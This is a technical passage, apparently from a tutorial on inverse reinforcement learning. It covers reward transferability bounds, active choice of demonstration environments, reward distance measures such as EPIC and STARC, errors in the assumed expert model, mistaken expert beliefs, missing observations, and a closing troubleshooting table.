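AIRL's runs varied widely in the flipped maze, with an average of 0.06 and a spread ten times as large. Only a fraction of the AIRL and NEAR runs learned anything useful. TRIRL did better everywhere, but its reward helped little under Martian gravity. Both TRIRL and AIRL scored higher with the damaged ant than when retrained on the healthy one, so the difference between the two tables does not measure how much the change in dynamics reduced performance.

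If a reward passes the retraining test but fails this one, the likely cause is a potential that made sense only under the old dynamics. A pass is harder to interpret because the new environment may have been too similar to the old one.

### How different the environments must be

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) works out when a recovered reward transfers. The earlier rank condition for two experts assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. With a finite set of recordings, both experts can appear nearly optimal under a reward that is the reverse of the true one.

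Their example uses the robot's two states and true reward, with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the buttons do nothing, and the robot lands on A 75% of the time whichever the operator presses. In the second, it lands on A 25% of the time, except that pressing stay on A raises this chance slightly, say to 26%. The rank condition holds, but an operator who likes B would press stay on A 49.8% of the time, and one who dislikes B just as much would press it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need about 50,000 choices to tell them apart. If the observer infers the wrong preference and somebody then repairs the buttons, the robot heads for B 29% of the time instead of 71%.

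Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping terms that demonstrations in one environment cannot reveal form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. The subspaces of two environments always share the constant rewards. Let θ be the smallest angle between them once these are set aside. If the angle is small, some potential that is invisible in the first environment is nearly invisible in the second too. They prove that if each expert falls short of optimal by at most $\hat\epsilon$ under the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most

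$$\frac{C\,\hat\epsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

under the true reward. With γ = 0.9, the robot's original and swapped wirings are 84° apart, and dividing by the squared sine multiplies the error by 2.2. The two environments with nearly useless buttons are 0.4° apart, which multiplies it by about 100,000.

The constant C makes the bound unsuitable for predicting actual losses, because for a soft-optimal expert it contains a factor that is already about 500 million when γ = 0.9, rewards go up to 1 and the entropy weight is 1. The bound is useful for its dependence on the angle, which also appeared in experiments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recorded two experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, then tested the recovered reward with a south wind and with no wind but reassigned actions. Stronger training winds produced a larger angle, and the reward transferred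 better.

A reward recovered from a single expert provably transfers to environments whose largest angle from the original is small. Success under a mild change is therefore weak evidence that the reward will transfer under a drastic one.

### Choosing where to record the expert

An engineer who can easily alter the environment should record the expert in environments that would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They estimate how sensitive the best policy in each available environment is to each combination of weights. They then request the next demonstration in the environment where this sensitivity is largest relative to what the existing recordings reveal.

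The test used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments, some much more informative than others. After 100 recordings, each method was tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Worst loss |
| --- | --- |
| IRL, most informative environment next | 12.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 20.0 |
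| IRL, one environment | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 96.1 |

IRL from one environment did worse than cloning, so inferring a reward helped in this test only when the recordings came from several environments. In a separate test with 100 mazes, choosing the most informative maze did as well with 20 recordings as taking each maze in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. If the expert wanders at random in such a maze, all the ordinary squares must be equally good.

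Villin and colleagues prove that the loss has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. The second comes from combinations of weights that no training environment reveals, and it can be reduced only by adding a new kind of environment, not by adding recordings. They have tested the method only in small environments that need no approximation.

### Comparing the reward with the true one

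In a benchmark, the true reward is known, so a researcher can compare it with the recovered one directly. The researcher has to remove shaping and scale before subtracting one from the other, because rewards that look quite different can be equivalent, as log π and the robot's true reward are under the original wiring.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such measure, the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC). It replaces each reward R with

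$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. Any potential in R then cancels. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that take the dynamics into account. One version computes the value V of each state for a fixed policy, such as pressing buttons at random, and replaces the reward with

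$$c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big].$$

Here, c is how much better an action is than following the fixed policy. Dividing c by its length removes the scale, and the distance between the results for two rewards lies between 0 and 2.

For the robot's true reward with γ = 0.5, random pressing gives V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 1.5, so from either pad, heading for B gets c = 0.25 and heading for A gets −0.25. With log π, both pads have a value of −1.448, and the four values of c are the same as for the true reward. After the swap, log π and the true reward give exactly opposite results, with the buttons that lead to B getting −0.25 under log π and 0.25 under the true reward. The earlier shaped reward, which adds Φ(s) and subtracts γΦ(s′) with Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0, also has the opposite signs to the true reward after the swap. It gives 1 for stay and 2 for move on A, and 1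 for stay and 0 for move on B, so after the swap heading for B gets c = −0.75 from either pad and heading for A gets 0.75.

| Recovered reward | STARC, old wiring | STARC, new wiring | EPIC, old wiring | EPIC, new wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward plus a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log π | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward (stay and move pay 1 and 2 on A, 1 and 0 on B) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
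| Constant | 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined |

The researcher has to test the reward in the environment where it will be used, because log π gets a perfect result with the old wiring. An equal mix of transitions from both wirings gives log π an EPIC distance of 0.71. Both distances also ignore how strong a preference is. They treat log π and the shaped reward alike after the swap, although a soft-optimal robot heads for B 38% of the time with log π and 18% of the time with the shaped reward.

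In the point maze, EPIC distances predicted which learned rewards would still work when used to train a new policy. With transitions from a random policy, the distance from the true reward was 0.04 and 0.07 for the rewards learned from labels and comparisons, and 0.57 and 0.78 for the two learned by AIRL. Gleave and colleagues also designed a bad reward that the test would miss. It equals the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert policies rarely or never go there, so the distance was at most 0.02 with transitions from either one, but a policy trained on this reward scored −30. Mixing transitions from both policies raised the distance to 0.40.

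EPIC also has to evaluate rewards on combinations of states that may never occur together, where a neural network's output can be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points this out and proposes a distance called DARD, which draws next states from the environment's dynamics instead.

STARC has stronger theoretical guarantees. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a given finite environment, the worst-case loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. EPIC's bound on the loss grows with the size of the true reward, so adding 1,000 to every reward weakens the bound without changing how any two policies compare. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the version of STARC above.

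In continuous environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate means little on its own. When Skalse and colleagues compared a robot arm's reward with a shaped copy of itself, the estimate was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward, so the ranking was still right.

### Changing the assumed model of the expert

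None of these tests shows whether the expert chose actions the way the algorithm assumed. Skalse and Abate study how far an expert can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. For a soft-optimal expert, the formula for the reward shows that some errors matter much more than others.

**Rationality.** Suppose the expert gives entropy a weight of τ, but the observer assumes a weight of 1. The observer then recovers r/τ plus shaping, which ranks all policies in the original environment correctly. This fails if the anchor has a known non-zero reward, because that reward is on a different scale from the rest. If an operator has τ = 2 and the observer correctly assumes that moving earns 0 on A and 1 on B, the method returns 0.17 for staying on A and 0.83 for staying on B, instead of 0 and 1.

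**Discount factor and dynamics.** Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor γ′ and transition probabilities P′, while the true ones are γ and P. The recovered reward r′ is then

$$r'=r+\text{shaping}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V'(s')\big]-\gamma'\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}\big[V'(s')\big],$$

where V′ is the value function that the algorithm happens to choose. The last two terms cancel only if the assumptions are right, and the demonstrations put no limit on V′. If the observer assumes 0.51 instead of 0.5 and V′ is 100 higher on B than on A, a robot trained on r′ heads for B only 38% of the time, even with the original wiring.

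Restricting the reward can make such a small error harmless. If the reward depends only on the pad, the observer would estimate the difference between the pads as 0.98 instead of 1. Larger errors can still reverse a predicted preference. Someone with γ = 0.5 who is indifferent between 1 now and a prize two steps later values the prize at 4. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 would estimate that value as 1.23 and wrongly predict that this person prefers 2 to the prize when both are available immediately.

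If the reward is unrestricted, some reward fits a soft-optimal expert perfectly under any assumed discount factor and dynamics, so a good fit to the recordings does not show that the model is right. The practical test is to infer the reward again under several plausible models and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Learning the model from the same recordings does not solve this in general. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the model together always allows degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple explanations.

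### Experts with wrong beliefs

The expert may also be mistaken about the environment. Suppose somebody swaps the robot's buttons without telling the operator, who keeps pressing the same buttons as before and so sends the robot to A 62% of the time. An observer who assumes that the operator knows the wiring and cares only about the pads would conclude that A is worth 1 more than B, when in fact B is worth 1 more than A.

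*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the expert's reward and beliefs about the dynamics together. A parameter λ sets how accurate the method assumes those beliefs to be. With λ = 0, two explanations fit the operator's behavior equally well: the operator likes B but is wrong about the wiring, or likes A and knows the wiring. A large λ selects the second explanation, which is false here. Trying several values of λ would at least show that the conclusion depends on it.

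Wei and colleagues found that a large λ makes the learner's policy robust, because the method then trains the policy against the worst dynamics still consistent with the data. Their algorithms outperformed earlier offline methods on simulated control tasks. Those results concern performance, so they do not show whether the method recovered the true reward or the expert's real beliefs.

### Information that nobody recorded

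An expert can also look irrational because the recordings leave something out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and that doctors make a mistake 25% of the time. A policy that maximises the recovered reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

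One method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data and freezes it. It then looks for the smallest adjustment to the reward for each patient that makes the doctors' actions look close to optimal. A large total adjustment means a lot of information may be missing. In experiments that included simulated navigation and cancer treatment, the adjustments grew with the amount of hidden information and were largely unaffected by missing features that didn't matter. The method can't reconstruct the missing variable. It also assumes that the doctors were right, so it would count any mistakes they made as missing information.

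### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The retrained policy does the task badly but earns at least as much recovered reward as the expert | The reward is constant, or accurate only near the original learner's behaviour | Fit the reward with a method that keeps the policy close to optimal for it, such as TRIRL |
| The retrained policy earns less recovered reward than the expert | Reinforcement learning failed | Check the training algorithm on a reward that is known to work |
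| Retraining works, but transfer fails | The reward contains a potential tied to the old dynamics | Use a correct anchor, a state-only reward if that is realistic, or recordings from a very different environment |
| More recordings no longer improve transfer | No training environment reveals the missing part of the reward | Add a new kind of environment |
| The distance from the true reward is small, but the retrained policy is bad | The comparison left out transitions that the new policy makes | Mix transitions from random and expert policies |
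| The inferred preference changes with the assumed discount factor or beliefs | The recordings cannot separate the reward from the model of the expert | Measure the discount factor or beliefs separately, or report only what holds under every plausible model |
| Experts act differently in states that look identical | Noise, different goals or missing observations | Ask the experts what they could see, and estimate how much information may be missing |
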